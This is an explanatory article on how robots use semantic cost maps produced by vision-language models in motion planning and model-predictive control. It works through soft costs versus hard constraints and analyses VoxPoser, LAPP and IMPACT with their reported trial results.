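# Semantic cost maps from vision-language models in robot motion planning and model-predictive control

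## What is a semantic cost map?

A semantic cost map is a grid of numbers, called costs, that a robot's planning software uses to choose a route. The cost of each place depends on what is there or what somebody has said about it. An ordinary cost map records only which places are occupied, while a semantic one can also record that an object is a wine glass, or that the owner of the house has typed "keep away from the vase". Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models and vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text as input, to help fill in these maps. The robots include arms fixed to a table and wheeled machines that drive along pavements.

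The map is an input to a motion planner, the program that takes the robot's position, a goal and a description of the surroundings, and works out a series of movements to reach the goal. Many paths are usually possible, so the planner needs a way to rank them. The common method is to give each candidate a single number, its cost, and look for the lowest. On a cost map, the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of the cells it crosses.

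### Prices and prohibitions

Suppose a straight path to the goal crosses five cells. Four cost 1 each and the fifth, next to a vase, costs 6, for a total of 10. A detour crosses seven cells at 1 each, for a total of 7, so the planner chooses the detour. If the cell by the vase cost 2 instead, the straight path would total 6 and the robot would drive past the vase. The two paths tie when that cell costs 3, a threshold that depends on the length of the detour and not on the vase. If a trolley parked in the corridor lengthens the detour to twelve cells, the planner chooses the straight path even with the vase cell at its original cost of 6, because 10 is less than 12.

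A penalty like this is a soft cost, which the planner may accept if the plan gains enough elsewhere. A hard constraint is a condition that every accepted plan must meet, whatever its other costs. If a hard constraint forbids the cell by the vase instead, the planner rejects every path through that cell before comparing total costs. If the trolley then blocks the detour altogether, no path remains and the robot stays where it is.

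Real cost maps often use one grid both to discourage a robot from crossing some cells and to forbid it from crossing others. *Contextualized Robot Navigation* (Lu, 2014) describes the convention in the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software for building robots. Each cell is one byte. A value of 0 means the cell is free, and values from 1 to 252 mean the robot may cross it at a cost. The planner must never route through a cell at or above the "lethal" cutoff of 253. The value 255 is reserved for "unknown".

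Soft costs are also harder to set than the five cells suggest. Lu studied a common way of protecting the space around a person, which adds a smooth hill of extra cost that is highest where the person is. The robot's path then depends on the balance between the height of the hill and the base cost of each step. In Lu's calculation, with a wide hill of height 98, the lowest-cost path makes a clear detour when each step costs 55, but goes straight over the top of the hill when each step costs 56. No step cost produces a path in between. In another trial, Lu used sensor data from a real robot with a person in front of it and raised the hill in stages. The planned path first moved outward, then at the highest setting came back as close to the person as it could get, because the hill had made the longer route cost as much as the direct one. Lu ran this analysis after an earlier experiment in which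 the robot's paths kept passing too close to people because of a default step cost of 50 that the team had not known about.

Many robots in this field use model-predictive control (MPC). The robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, then observes its surroundings and plans again, often several times a second. Many MPC programs sample a batch of candidate action sequences, simulate each one in a model of the robot and its surroundings (a rollout), add up the cost along the way, and act on those with low total cost. Because MPC recalculates these costs every cycle, a change to the cost map alters the robot's motion almost at once, so MPC is well suited to instructions that arrive halfway through a task.

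In an MPC problem, a designer can put a rule such as "do not hit the table" either in the sum to minimise, where it acts as a soft cost, or in the list of conditions after "subject to", where it acts as a hard constraint. You usually can't tell which the designer chose from an ordinary English description of the robot, such as "it avoids collisions".

### What geometry leaves out

Depth cameras and laser scanners measure surfaces. A pillow and a wine glass of about the same size fill about the same cells, so a purely geometric map assigns them the same cost, even though a robot arm can safely brush against the pillow and should never touch the glass. Similarly, a map built from height alone treats mown grass and pavement as equally good to drive on because both are flat. According to a tutorial from Nav2, the navigation software for the current version of ROS, the usual sensors report where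 obstacles are, but not what they are or how the robot should treat them. The tutorial adds that these sensors have trouble with cables, kerbs and spills, which barely rise above the floor.

The missing information is often a matter of degree, so it suits a numerical cost. *IMPACT* (2025), a system for robot arms that have to reach through clutter, sends a labelled picture of the scene to the VLM GPT-4o and gets back a number for each object, higher where contact would do more harm. In one scene, a wine glass got 8 and a toy bear got 3. Measuring the objects' shapes would not have produced that ordering. The numbers have no unit, so the 8 is meaningful only relative to the 3 and to the cost the planner assigns to a longer reach, just as the 6 in the five-cell example was meaningful only relative to the detour.

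### From force fields to a trained network

Steering a robot by adding up attractions and repulsions is a much older idea than any of these models. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (Khatib, 1986) describes a robot arm moving through an artificial force field in which the goal attracts the arm and every obstacle repels it. The forces add, so a second obstacle means a second term. The repulsion is zero beyond a set distance from the obstacle and rises towards infinity as the arm nears the surface, which in theory prohibits contact. A grid of finite costs can't prohibit anything in this way unless somebody adds a cutoff like the one in ROS.

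Khatib described obstacles only by shape, using planes, cylinders, cones and similar forms, so the potential field could not treat a glass cylinder differently from a cardboard one. In a cluttered space, the pushes and pulls can also cancel out, so that the arm stops before it reaches the goal. Khatib acknowledged this weakness, and later work inherited it. Engineers call this stopping point a local minimum because every small move from it looks worse, even though a better position exists further away.

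The first widely used semantic costs for mobile robots came from work on a problem with storing map data in a single grid. In *Layered costmaps for context-sensitive navigation*, Lu, Hershberger and Smart (2014) observed that a single grid works poorly when its values must express more than "occupied" and "free". In Lu's example, the map shows an obstacle where the laser reports empty space. The obstacle may have been a person who has since walked away, in which case the software should clear the cell. It may also be a glass wall that the laser cannot detect, in which case clearing the cell would send the robot into it. A single grid can't distinguish the two cases because it stores each cell's value without the reason for it.

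Their remedy was to keep a separate layer for each kind of information and combine the layers into the grid that the planner uses. How the layers are combined matters a good deal for safety. Programmers could then add layers for social customs. One of Lu's layers raises costs around people, especially in the direction they are walking, and another raises costs on the left side of a corridor so that the robot keeps right. A third layer covers caution zones, which an operator marks by hand. Lu's example is a kitchen with hazardous liquids, given a cost high enough that the robot enters only when there is no other option. As the five-cell example implies, this works only if the kitchen's cost exceeds that of the longest detour the building might require, which someone has to calculate.

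These maps were semantic, but people wrote every bit of the meaning in advance. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, had a typed sentence produce the map. Their robot arm ran sampling-based MPC on a sum with three parts:

task cost + base cost + language cost

The task cost is typically the distance to the goal. The base cost covers collisions and joint limits. The language cost comes from a neural network that takes the sentence and an overhead image and returns two flat maps, one that assigns a cost to each position and one that governs speed. The network includes CLIP, an existing model that links images with text, which the team left unchanged. They trained the rest of the network on images and sentences paired with either a demonstrated path or a finished cost map. For "stay away from" an object, the target map was a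 cone, highest at the object's centre and falling steadily with distance. For "go to the left of the bottle", it was a channel of falling cost along a demonstrated path, with everything else masked.

An instruction to stay away from something went onto a list, and its cost stayed in the sum from then on. An instruction to go somewhere switched the task cost off until the arm arrived, then switched it back on. Sharma and colleagues call the stay-away instructions constraints, as is common in this literature, but they describe a soft cost, which is added to the sum in the same way as the cost for collision avoidance.

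The planner alone got stuck in local minima in 6.4% of the simulated problems. One typed correction from a person freed it in 81% of those cases, and a second raised the figure to 93%. The network was less consistent when it had only the sentence to work from and the planner wasn't given the goal's coordinates. "Stay away" instructions succeeded 95% of the time, "left of" 45% and "behind" 20%. When the scene contained two objects of the same type, the network drew a path to each.

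The main limit was the network's object vocabulary. The demonstrations came from 100 simulated scenes, each with two objects from a set of four: a cracker box, a bleach bottle, a can of spam and a bottle of mustard. On the physical arm, the network handled unfamiliar wording in 17 of 20 trials, but it succeeded with only 4 of 10 objects outside the training set. It worked with cups, a plate, a fork and a ketchup bottle, and failed with objects including a banana, a book and a screwdriver. Ten objects is a small sample, but weaker performance on new objects is not surprising. To extend the system reliably to the many other objects in a household, somebody would have had to collect more labelled scenes.

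### Typed words in place of training data

From 2023 on, two kinds of ready-made model removed most of that work. Large language models had learned much of what people know about objects from text, for instance that one should be careful around a vase. Open-vocabulary detectors could find an object in a picture from its typed name, where older detectors had a fixed list of classes. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined the two in *VoxPoser*, where a language model writes a short program that calls the detector and fills a 3D grid with values. Neither model needs extra training. They name the work of Sharma and colleagues as the closest to their own. They also acknowledge that their method resembles potential fields, since a drawer handle still attracts the robot and a vase still repels it, but the objects are now identified by name.

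Detectors of this sort supply the step that researchers call grounding, the link from a word such as "vase" to particular pixels or positions. By 2026 it had become something a hobbyist could set up. The Nav2 tutorial uses SAM3, a model from Meta that outlines whatever the user types, and a user can change the list of words while the robot is running. In the example settings the floor costs between 15 and 30. A class named "avoid", which covers walls, furniture and "person, dog, or cat", costs between 150 and 254. Most of that range lies below the lethal cutoff that Lu describes, so a wall, or a cat, can sit in the map as a soft cost. (The demonstration switches off the laser and depth layers on purpose, and the tutorial advises against doing that in a real product.)

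*RECAST* (2026), a navigation system, has a VLM name the surfaces and objects in view and score how easily the robot can cross each one. A sidewalk, for example, scores higher than gravel. An instruction changes these scores directly and can lower an obstacle's score to zero, in which case the software prohibits the robot from crossing it.

Vision-language models replaced the labelled data and much of the hand-written code. The planner still adds up costs and returns the plan with the lowest total. A phrase like "avoid the vase" becomes a semantic term, the part of the map or objective that comes from one phrase about one labelled object. In most designs, this term is added to the terms for everything else the robot must account for. The remaining questions are how a phrase is matched to pixels and converted into a cost with a particular weight, and when a semantic term can override a safety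 limit even though nobody has retrained a model or changed the planner's code.

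## How does VoxPoser turn a sentence into a robot's path?

VoxPoser takes a typed instruction and images from depth cameras and produces a path for a robot arm's end-effector, the hand or tool at its tip (here a gripper). Huang and colleagues explain the system with the instruction "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase". In their 2023 experiments, the language model GPT-4 writes short Python programs that fill 3D grids, and a motion planner searches those grids for a path. GPT-4 does not control the arm directly because motors need a fast stream of numerical commands, which the team thought impractical for a language model to generate.

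### From the sentence to a program

VoxPoser calls GPT-4 several times with different prompts, each containing 5 to 20 worked examples. The first call splits the instruction into sub-tasks, such as "grasp the drawer handle" and "pull open the drawer". The next call takes one sub-task, identifies the grids it needs and describes each in words. A separate call turns each description into code. For the first sub-task, an affordance map attracts the gripper to the handle and an avoidance map repels it from the vase. Three more kinds of grid specify the gripper's orientation, its speed, and whether it is open or closed.

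The program below shows what GPT-4 might write for the first sub-task. The function names come from the paper, but the numbers are invented, and the real system would generate the two maps in separate calls.

```python
affordance_map = get_empty_affordance_map()
handle = detect("top drawer handle")[0]
x, y, z = handle["position"]
affordance_map[x, y, z] = 1

avoidance_map = get_empty_avoidance_map()
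vase = detect("vase")[0]
set_voxel_by_radius(avoidance_map, vase["position"],
                    radius_cm=10, value=1)

execute(gripper, affordance_map, avoidance_map)
```

The `detect` function returns a list with one entry for each matching object, and `[0]` picks the first. If two vases stood on the table, this program would protect only one.

GPT-4 also has to include the warning about the vase in every call. Suppose it includes the warning in "grasp the drawer handle" but leaves it out of "pull open the drawer". The arm would then pull the drawer open with no extra cost around the vase. The software would report no error, because the `execute` function treats the maps as optional and an empty avoidance map contains only zeros. This follows from the design, but the team did not report it happening. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the splitting step extensively,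 and their simulated tests skip it because each simulated task has only one phase.

Because GPT-4 writes programs, it can also produce behaviour that nobody programmed for the particular request. When a user mentioned being left-handed while the robot was setting a table, VoxPoser moved the fork from the right of the bowl to the left. When a user asked for a drawer to be opened "precisely by half", the system had no model of the drawer from which to calculate the halfway point, so it opened the drawer fully, recorded how far the handle had travelled, and closed it to the midpoint. This method would not suit a user who wanted the drawer only half open because a vase stood in front of it, since the robot opens the drawer fully first. Both examples are demonstrations, not scored trials.

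### From the program to a grid

When the program calls `detect("vase")`, three existing vision models run in sequence. OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector, draws a box around whatever best matches the word. Segment Anything, which outlines objects, turns the box into a mask that covers only the vase's pixels. XMem, a video tracker, follows that mask from frame to frame. The depth camera supplies a distance for each pixel in the mask, so the software can convert the mask into a cloud of 3D points. These points ground the word "vase" by giving the vase's position in the robot's workspace.

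Each value map divides the workspace into a million cells, or voxels (100 × 100 × 100). To mark the vase, GPT-4 can call `set_voxel_by_radius`, which takes a map, a centre, a radius in centimetres and a value, and writes that value into every cell within the radius. The instruction "watch out for the vase" includes neither a radius nor a value, so GPT-4 picks both, guided by the examples in its prompt and what it learned about vases in training.

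The radius determines how much of the vase the sphere covers. In a workspace one metre across, each cell is one centimetre wide, and a radius of 10 cm marks about 4,200 of the million cells. If the vase is 30 cm tall and the program centres the sphere halfway up, the sphere extends from 5 cm to 25 cm above the table and misses the top 5 cm of the vase, probably its most fragile part. A more careful program could start from the vase's actual shape, because `detect` also returns a grid of the cells that the object occupies, but the interface doesn't require GPT-4 to use that grid.

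At this stage, both maps are mostly zeros. Far from the handle, all the neighbouring cells would score the same, and a planner would have no basis for choosing a direction. VoxPoser therefore smooths the maps. It applies a Euclidean distance transform to the affordance map, which calculates each cell's distance from the marked one. Each step towards the handle then improves the score, wherever the gripper is in the workspace. VoxPoser blurs the avoidance map with a Gaussian filter, which turns the sharp edge of the sphere into a slope, but the repulsion still fades out a short way from the vase.

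### The objective and its constraint

For each sub-task, Huang and colleagues write the planning problem as:

minimise F_task(T, ℓ) + F_control(τ), subject to C(T)

Here ℓ is the sub-task in words, τ is the robot's path, and T is everything that happens in the scene, including the robot's motion. F_task measures how badly the outcome fits the words, and F_control adds a penalty for effort or time. C(T) is the list of hard constraints.

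A score for how well a motion fits a sentence is hard to write down directly. VoxPoser approximates it by adding up the map values along the path:

F_task = −[V(p₁) + V(p₂) + … + V(pₙ)]

V is the combined value map, and p₁ to pₙ are the cells the gripper passes through. The minus sign turns values into costs, so a path through high-value cells near the handle has a low cost. Cells around the vase should have low values in V, so a path through them has a high cost.

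To build the combined map, the motion planner normalises the affordance and avoidance maps, which puts their numbers on a common scale, and weights them 2 and 1. The paper's description of this step is loose about signs. It defines the cost map as the negative of the weighted sum of the two maps, which, read literally, would make a high avoidance value lower the cost and attract the gripper to the vase. The documentation of the programming interface rules this out, because it states that a high value in an avoidance map repels. The reading that fits both is:

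cost of a cell = avoidance − 2 × affordance

Huang and colleagues fixed the weights at 2 and 1, and GPT-4 has no function for changing them. If the normalisation stretches each map to run from 0 to 1, as is common, a single avoidance zone ends up equally high whether GPT-4 gave it a value of 1 or 100. The value would then matter only for ranking avoided objects against each other, such as a vase above a cardboard box. The radius would still have its full effect, because stretching the values does not change which cells the zone covers.

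The vase appears only in F_task. C(T) contains the dynamics and kinematics, meaning how the arm can move and how its surroundings respond. These conditions exclude a path that the arm's joints can't follow, but not one that passes through the vase's avoidance zone, so "Watch out for the vase" is a soft cost. Huang and colleagues often call avoidance maps "constraints", as Sharma and colleagues did with their stay-away instructions, but in the optimisation problem the avoidance map is part of the objective.

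The documented functions let a program find objects, write values into maps and start a motion, but none of them adds a condition to C(T), so GPT-4 could not add one by writing better code. The interface also has no counterpart to the lethal value in a ROS cost map.

VoxPoser does not convert its speed and orientation maps into costs. The planner first finds a series of positions using only the affordance and avoidance maps, and the software then reads off the orientation, speed and gripper setting for each position. A speed map starts with 1 in every cell, and a program can write 0.5 around the vase to halve the speed there. The handle's attraction can't outweigh that 0.5 because the planner never adds the two together. The system therefore enforces "slow down near the vase" more strictly than "stay away from the vase", provided that GPT-4 writes the map correctly and the detector finds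 the vase. This priority is odd if the concern is breakage, although a slow collision does less damage than a fast one.

### Planning again five times a second

Huang and colleagues describe a general method in which the planner samples random paths, scores each one and keeps the best. For gripper motions, however, they used a greedy search in their experiments, which builds a path by repeatedly taking the best available next step. This is quick, but it doesn't compare complete paths, so it may miss the one with the lowest total cost. It can also get stuck in a local minimum, as Khatib's force fields could, for example when two objects the gripper should avoid stand close together between it and the handle. Huang and colleagues describe the resulting positions as collision-free, but their formal problem has no separate condition for collisions.

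As usual in MPC, the robot carries out only the first waypoint before the planner makes a new path, here five times a second. GPT-4 is far too slow to write new programs at that rate. But its output stays the same throughout a task, as Huang and colleagues explain on the project's web page, so the system stores the code and reruns it on new images. If somebody slides the vase 20 cm to the left, the next run detects its new position and moves the avoidance zone with it.

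The 10 cm radius in the illustration and the list of things to avoid would not change, because both are part of the stored text. If somebody put a full glass of water beside the vase after GPT-4 had written the program, the program would have no code to detect it. VoxPoser reacts quickly when a named object moves, but GPT-4 decides which objects matter and how much space they need only at the start of the sub-task.

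The planner also needs to predict how the surroundings will change. When the gripper is the thing to be moved, VoxPoser assumes that nothing else in the scene changes and relies on the next images to correct that assumption. The planner can penalize a path for entering the avoidance zone around a vase, but it does not predict whether the vase will fall or break, so the numbers that GPT-4 wrote must capture how much worse it is to smash the vase than to narrowly miss it.

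Sometimes the value map guides an object instead of the gripper, as when the instruction is to push a block to a corner. The cost then depends on where the block goes, so the planner has to work out how the robot should move it. VoxPoser does this with a simple model of pushing on a flat surface, which takes a contact point, a direction and a distance. The model predicts the result of a push by shifting the block's point cloud by that distance in that direction. The planner tries random combinations of the three settings, picks one whose predicted result scores well, and runs a ready-made pushing motion with it.

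### The rest of the arm

The planner calculates the task cost by looking up one position for each step of the path. In the drawer example, this is the gripper's position. Huang and colleagues list as a limitation that their planner considers only the end-effector's trajectory, so the forearm and elbow can enter the avoidance zone without adding to the cost. A separate controller moves the joints so that the gripper follows its waypoints.

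The robot in these experiments, a Franka Emika Panda, has seven joints. Six numbers are enough to fix a gripper's position and orientation, so the elbow can usually move through a range of positions while the gripper stays still. The avoidance map doesn't affect which of these positions is chosen. While reaching over the vase, the arm could knock it over with its elbow even if the gripper stayed well clear of the zone, and the formula would not penalize the path.

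Even the gripper is wider than the single cell that the formula checks. Suppose the vase has a radius of 6 cm and the avoidance zone a radius of 10 cm, measured from the vase's centre. A gripper that extends 8 cm to each side of its reference point can touch the vase while that point is still 14 cm from the centre, which is outside the zone unless the blur adds enough margin. A long spoon in the gripper makes the problem worse. GPT-4 would have to allow for all this when it picks the radius, but it has no information about the gripper's width unless the prompt includes it or gives an example with large enough distances. Huang and colleagues suggest planning for the whole arm as a likely improvement. This would remove the elbow problem, but the avoidance map would still be a soft cost.

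### What the trials on the real robot found

The team tested five tabletop tasks, with ten trials of each task in each condition. The tasks were to move to one object while staying away from another, set out utensils for pasta, close a drawer, twist open a vitamin bottle, and sweep paper into a dustpan. In half the trials, they disturbed the robot following a sequence chosen in advance. They applied random forces to the arm, moved objects and, in tasks where the robot was moving an object, undid its progress, such as by pulling open a drawer as the robot closed it.

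The VoxPoser paper compares its method with a variant of Code as Policies, an earlier system in which a language model also writes robot programs. The variant's programs use a short list of ready-made actions: move to a position, rotate, set the speed, and open or close the gripper. They have no maps, so the language model itself has to choose positions that take the robot around an object.

| | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
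|---|---|---|
| VoxPoser, all five tasks | 88% | 70% |
| Ready-made actions, all five tasks | 24% | 0% |
| VoxPoser, "Move and Avoid" only | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

VoxPoser succeeded in 44 of 50 undisturbed trials and 35 of 50 disturbed ones. Huang and colleagues credit its recovery from disturbances to the combination of value maps and constant replanning, which is plausible given that the other system failed every disturbed trial. The comparison slightly favors VoxPoser, because the other system depends on the quality of its list of ready-made actions. Huang and colleagues deliberately left skills such as "pick and place" off that list, on the grounds that they would suit only particular tasks.

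Of the five scored tasks, "Move and Avoid" is the closest to the sentence about the vase, which was not itself scored. Its instructions had the form "move to the top of the mug while staying away from the banana", with both objects picked at random from an apple, a banana, a yellow bowl, headphones, a mug and a wooden block. The system succeeded in nine of ten trials, which is encouraging given that it had no training on these tasks. But this is very weak evidence of safety, because with only ten trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%.

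A success rate also omits most of what a safety engineer would ask for. It does not include the closest distance between the robot and the object, so a pass with a centimetre to spare counts the same as one with 20. It does not separate a gripper that never reached the mug from one that hit the banana, though only the second failure would matter if the banana were a vase. It does not include contact force or how often the forearm or elbow touched something. It also does not show how often the object to be avoided was in the way. When that object was well off to one side, even a robot that ignored the instruction to avoid it would have passed.

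Opening things that resist was much harder. In simulation, VoxPoser's paths alone opened a door in 6.7% of attempts, a window in 3.3% and a fridge in 18.3%. The paths were roughly sensible, such as pressing down a door handle before pulling, but the system had no good model of how the door would respond. The team then let the robot practise with small random variations on these paths and trained a neural network to predict the results. After less than three minutes of practice on average, success rose to 88.3% for the door, 80.0% for the window and 91.7% for the fridge. Robots that practised without VoxPoser's paths hit a 12-hour limit and did worse on all three. This is good evidence that maps generated from language can guide where a robot tries to act, but that they lack much of the information it needs once it touches something.

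### New instructions in simulation

The team used simulation to test how well VoxPoser handles unfamiliar wording. They wrote 13 instruction templates for a table with coloured blocks, coloured lines and a cabinet, and filled in details such as colours and distances at random. They kept some templates and details out of both VoxPoser's prompts and the training data for a rival system. The rival was a variant of Sharma and colleagues' method that used a U-Net, a neural network that turns an image into a map with the same layout.

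On new templates with new details, VoxPoser succeeded in 65.0% of episodes that involved handling objects and 76.7% of those that involved spatial conditions on the path. The language model with ready-made actions succeeded in 17.5% and 25.0%, and the U-Net failed every time. In one of the training tasks it had learned, moving to a place while staying on one side of a block, the U-Net succeeded in all 20 episodes with familiar colours and positions but in only 2 of 20 with new ones. VoxPoser's success rate on the same task also fell, from 95% to 50%.

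Most of VoxPoser's advantage over ready-made actions came from tasks where the shape or speed of the path mattered. For plain grasping at a given speed, the ready-made actions succeeded more often, at 75% with familiar details and 70% with new ones, against 65% and 40% for VoxPoser. When the instruction was to move somewhere "while staying at least" a given number of centimetres from a block, VoxPoser succeeded 85% and 90% of the time, against 15% and 20% for the ready-made actions. This task, with distances from 3 to 11 cm, is the study's closest test of a stated safety distance. VoxPoser failed in 5 of 40 episodes, which would be tolerable for coloured blocks but not for a rule that protects someone's hand, though the totals don't separate out the failures that broke the distance rule. In a separate analysis, the team found that perception was the largest source of error.

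In two templates that differ by a single clause, VoxPoser succeeded in 31 of 40 episodes when told to push a block to a named place, and in 20 of 40 when the instruction added "while staying away from" an obstacle. A drop this large would rarely occur by chance in samples of this size. The obstacle may have made the pushing itself harder, or the avoidance cost may have been too weak to keep the block clear, or so strong that it stopped the block from reaching its target. The reported figures are consistent with all three explanations, and each would require a different fix.

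## How can a model decide which objects a robot may touch?

VoxPoser makes a robot avoid a vase only if someone mentions the vase. But in a crowded cupboard, the robot may be unable to reach a jar at the back without touching something, so the system must identify which objects the robot can brush against or push aside. The user can list these objects, or a vision-language model can assess every object in view.

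### A list of permitted objects

In *Language-Conditioned Path Planning* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the user lists the objects the robot may touch, such as "pringles, cheezit". The planner, LAPP, replaces the usual collision checker with a neural network that takes this list, one camera image and the angles of the robot's joints. The network returns the probability that the arm, in that position, would hit something not on the list. LAPP treats a probability above 0.5 as a collision, and a valid path contains no collisions.

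The phrase therefore changes a hard constraint, whereas a phrase in VoxPoser only adds a soft cost. Once an object is on the list, touching it adds no cost, whether the arm grazes it or shoves it across the table. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't model what happens after contact, including what a pushed object might hit.

The network was also often wrong. In simulated tests with one named object, it was correct for 78.9% of arm positions, whereas random guessing would average 50%. Accuracy fell to 63.9% when the team used synonyms, such as "beanie" for a hat, and to 54.7% for kinds of objects missing from the training data.

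A later planner for a car-like robot, described in *Direct Contact-Tolerant Motion Planning With Vision Language Models* (2026), uses a VLM to mark the parts of a camera image that the robot may touch, without anyone having to name the objects. As the robot moves, the software carries those marks from frame to frame and transfers them to the points in the robot's current scan.

### A score for every object

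A team at the University of Southern California first posted *IMPACT* in March 2025 and later revised it. The user names only the target, and GPT-4o gives everything else in view an integer cost from 0 to 10. For example, it gave a wine glass an 8 and a toy bear a 3. The team sets the target's cost to −1.

The full prompt on the *IMPACT* project page instructs GPT-4o to consider what an object is made of, how steadily it stands, whether liquid is present and what the object might knock over. For example, a sugar box is sturdy but should get a higher score if it stands next to a wine glass. Karan Owalekar, one of the system's developers, made the same point when he called a plastic bottle beside a glass one "equally risky" in an interview with Bovitz (2026) for *New AI Lets Robots Decide Which Collisions Are Safe*.

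Owalekar also told Bovitz that people can trace and explain every decision the system makes. That is only partly true, because GPT-4o is prompted to return scores without reasons. If the arm knocks over a glass, an engineer can see that GPT-4o gave the glass a 3 but can't find out why.

In the first version, the software copied each object's score into the 3D grid cells that the object occupied, and a standard planner searched the grid for a low-cost path. Each object had a single score, and therefore the same cost from every side, so the grid couldn't represent that the sugar box is dangerous only if the robot pushes it towards the wine glass.

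### Adding a direction to the cost

The revised version flattens the same kind of 3D grid into a top-down map of the table. Each map cell keeps the highest cost found at any height, so the empty air above a short glass has the same cost as the glass.

The software then samples pushes on each object in different directions and predicts what the object would run into. A push that sends it into free space gets a safety score of 1. The score is 0.6 if the object would hit something with a low cost, 0.1 if it would hit something with a high cost, and 0.025 if it would hit the target. From these outcomes the software works out a score f for each direction, where 1 is safest. (The prompt also calls GPT-4o's numbers "safety scores", although there a high number means danger.)

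The final cost combines the two:

M′ = aM + (1 − a)(10 − 10f)

M is the cost based on GPT-4o's score, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the score counts relative to the direction. Suppose a = 0.5 and a toy bear has a score of 3. If the robot pushes the bear in a fairly safe direction, with f = 0.8, the final cost is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. In a bad direction, with f = 0.2, it is 1.5 + 4 = 5.5. The second cost is higher because the bear, though just as soft, would probably hit something that matters.

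The A* planner searches this map by building paths step by step, always extending the one with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. Here, each step moves the gripper, rotates it, or pushes an object with it. The cost of a push is a fixed amount for the effort plus the directional cost from the map.

The planner also adds a penalty for each gripper position. The penalty includes the average cost of all the cells the gripper covers, whereas VoxPoser used the cost of only one cell. It also includes a term for touching a low-cost object and another that grows as the gripper gets closer to a high-cost object.

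### Where the price becomes a ban

So far the scores act only as penalties, but there is also a cutoff. The robot may push an object with a score of 5 or lower. An object with a score of 6 or higher counts as high-cost, and the planner rejects any position in which the gripper would overlap it, however long the detour. This is a hard constraint, much like the lethal value in a ROS cost map. The planner also rejects positions that cover any cell above a set maximum in the final map.

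A one-point difference in GPT-4o's score can therefore change what the robot is allowed to do. Suppose a spray bottle could be pushed in a direction with f = 0.8, again with a = 0.5. If GPT-4o gives it a 5, the final cost is 3.5 and the robot may push it, but a 6 raises the final cost to 4, and the gripper must not touch it.

The cutoff is useful because the formula alone can rank objects oddly. A coffee cup with a score of 8 and nothing behind it (f = 1) has a final cost of 4, compared with 5.5 for pushing the toy bear in a bad direction, so a planner using only final costs would favor pushing the cup. The ban on high-cost objects prevents this, provided that GPT-4o scores the cup at 6 or above. If GPT-4o mistakes china for plastic and gives the cup a 5, neither the ban nor the penalty for coming too close applies.

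The cutoff can also cancel the benefit of the directional scores. If the revised version still uses the published prompt, GPT-4o might raise the sugar box's score to 6 because of the wine glass on its right. The planner would then rule out contact with the box from any side, even though pushing it to the left would be harmless.

### What it costs to forbid all contact

The team tested the revised system in 20 simulated scenes, with 3,200 trials across all the methods they compared.

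| Method | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| *IMPACT*, revised version | 73.75% |
| The same without directional analysis | 57.5% |
| LAPP | 25% |
| A* with all contact forbidden | 15.75% |

A trial counted as a success only if the arm reached the target and any contact along the way was acceptable. A robot that touched the wine glass on its way to the jar, for example, failed the trial even though it reached its target. The team recorded reaching the target separately, and some of the other methods did that far more often than they succeeded.

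The first and last rows differ by 58 percentage points, so forbidding contact greatly reduces performance on crowded tables. About 42 of those points separate the planner that forbids contact from the version without directional analysis, and directional analysis accounts for the other 16. On a clear table, forbidding contact would not reduce performance.

A robot can still hit objects when its planner forbids all contact. In one scene from the first version's tests, a spray bottle, a power drill and a wine glass stood in front of the target, a jar. The collision-free planner treated all three as equally untouchable and aimed for the gap between them. Its path ran so close to the wine glass that the arm hit it while carrying out the plan. The team's own system accepted contact with the spray bottle.

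In the same scene, LAPP was allowed to collide with the spray bottle and the power drill. It avoided the glass, but it pushed the spray bottle in front of the arm until the bottle blocked the way to the jar. Xie and colleagues had already described this weakness. In some other scenes, LAPP found no path. Its low score is probably due as much to its network, which Xie and colleagues trained in simulation on only eight kinds of object, as to the idea of a permission list.

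The team also tested the first version without GPT-4o's scores, by setting every object's cost to 0. Success fell from 63.25% to 42.75% with RRT*, a planner that samples many random positions and keeps improving its best path, and from 58.75% to 45.5% with the simpler RRT. With MPC it hardly changed, from 41% to 39.5%. MPC looks only a short way ahead, so it may commit to a route before the fragile object enters its calculation.

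This is good evidence that some costs are better than none. It is weaker evidence for GPT-4o's judgement, because a planner with every cost at 0 incurs no penalty for touching anything. A harder test would have compared GPT-4o's costs with a cost of 5 for every object, or with a short handwritten list that set glass at 8 and everything else at 3.

### On a real table

The real-robot results published with the first version are much closer together. A robot arm worked at a 68 by 56 cm table in ten scenes arranged by a person. The team's system succeeded in 63% of trials. LAPP, which the team had adapted using 20 labelled photographs, succeeded in 54% of trials in the nine scenes with familiar objects. In the tenth scene, which had new objects, LAPP succeeded in 50% of trials and the team's system in 70%.

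If the team split the 200 real trials evenly, each method had about 100, and a gap of roughly nine points could easily be chance. In the tenth scene, one method would then have succeeded in seven of ten trials and the other in five. The first version's practical advantage, that it needed no labelled photographs of the objects, is easier to defend.

Some failures had little to do with the scores. In one trial, part of the robot got stuck on a box. In another, the arm hit a glass bottle, which fell against the target, a tomato, and sent it rolling away. The robot followed its path without checking the cameras again, so it couldn't respond to either problem. The team also lists cases in which GPT-4o's scores didn't match what people would want.

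### Is a guess about fragility good enough?

GPT-4o's score is a guess based on an object's appearance. The model can't weigh a bottle to find out whether it is full, and a photograph may not show that a mug is cracked. A robotics engineer could reasonably object that nobody should plan physical contact based on such a guess.

The team's main physical evidence is how far objects moved. In the first version's simulated trials, the system with RRT* displaced high-cost objects less than the other methods did and made shorter contacts, so the scores do influence the robot's behaviour as intended. But GPT-4o itself decides which objects are high-cost. If it wrongly gave a crystal vase a score of 2, pushing the vase across the table would not add to the total displacement of high-cost objects.

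Displacement also doesn't measure damage, because a tumbler can slide five centimetres unharmed and a wine glass can crack while barely moving.

The human study is better evidence because the participants didn't use GPT-4o's labels. In the first version's study, 27 people answered 43 questions each. For each question, they watched two videos of the same scene, one from the team's system and one from another method, without being told which was which, and judged which was more acceptable. Overall, they preferred the team's system to every alternative. In the comparison with LAPP, most participants preferred the team's system on six of eight questions, preferred LAPP on one and had no strong preference on the other. This suggests that the robot's choices usually look sensible to people. But the participants, like GPT-4o, were judging by appearance, so they could have made the same mistakes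 about what would break.

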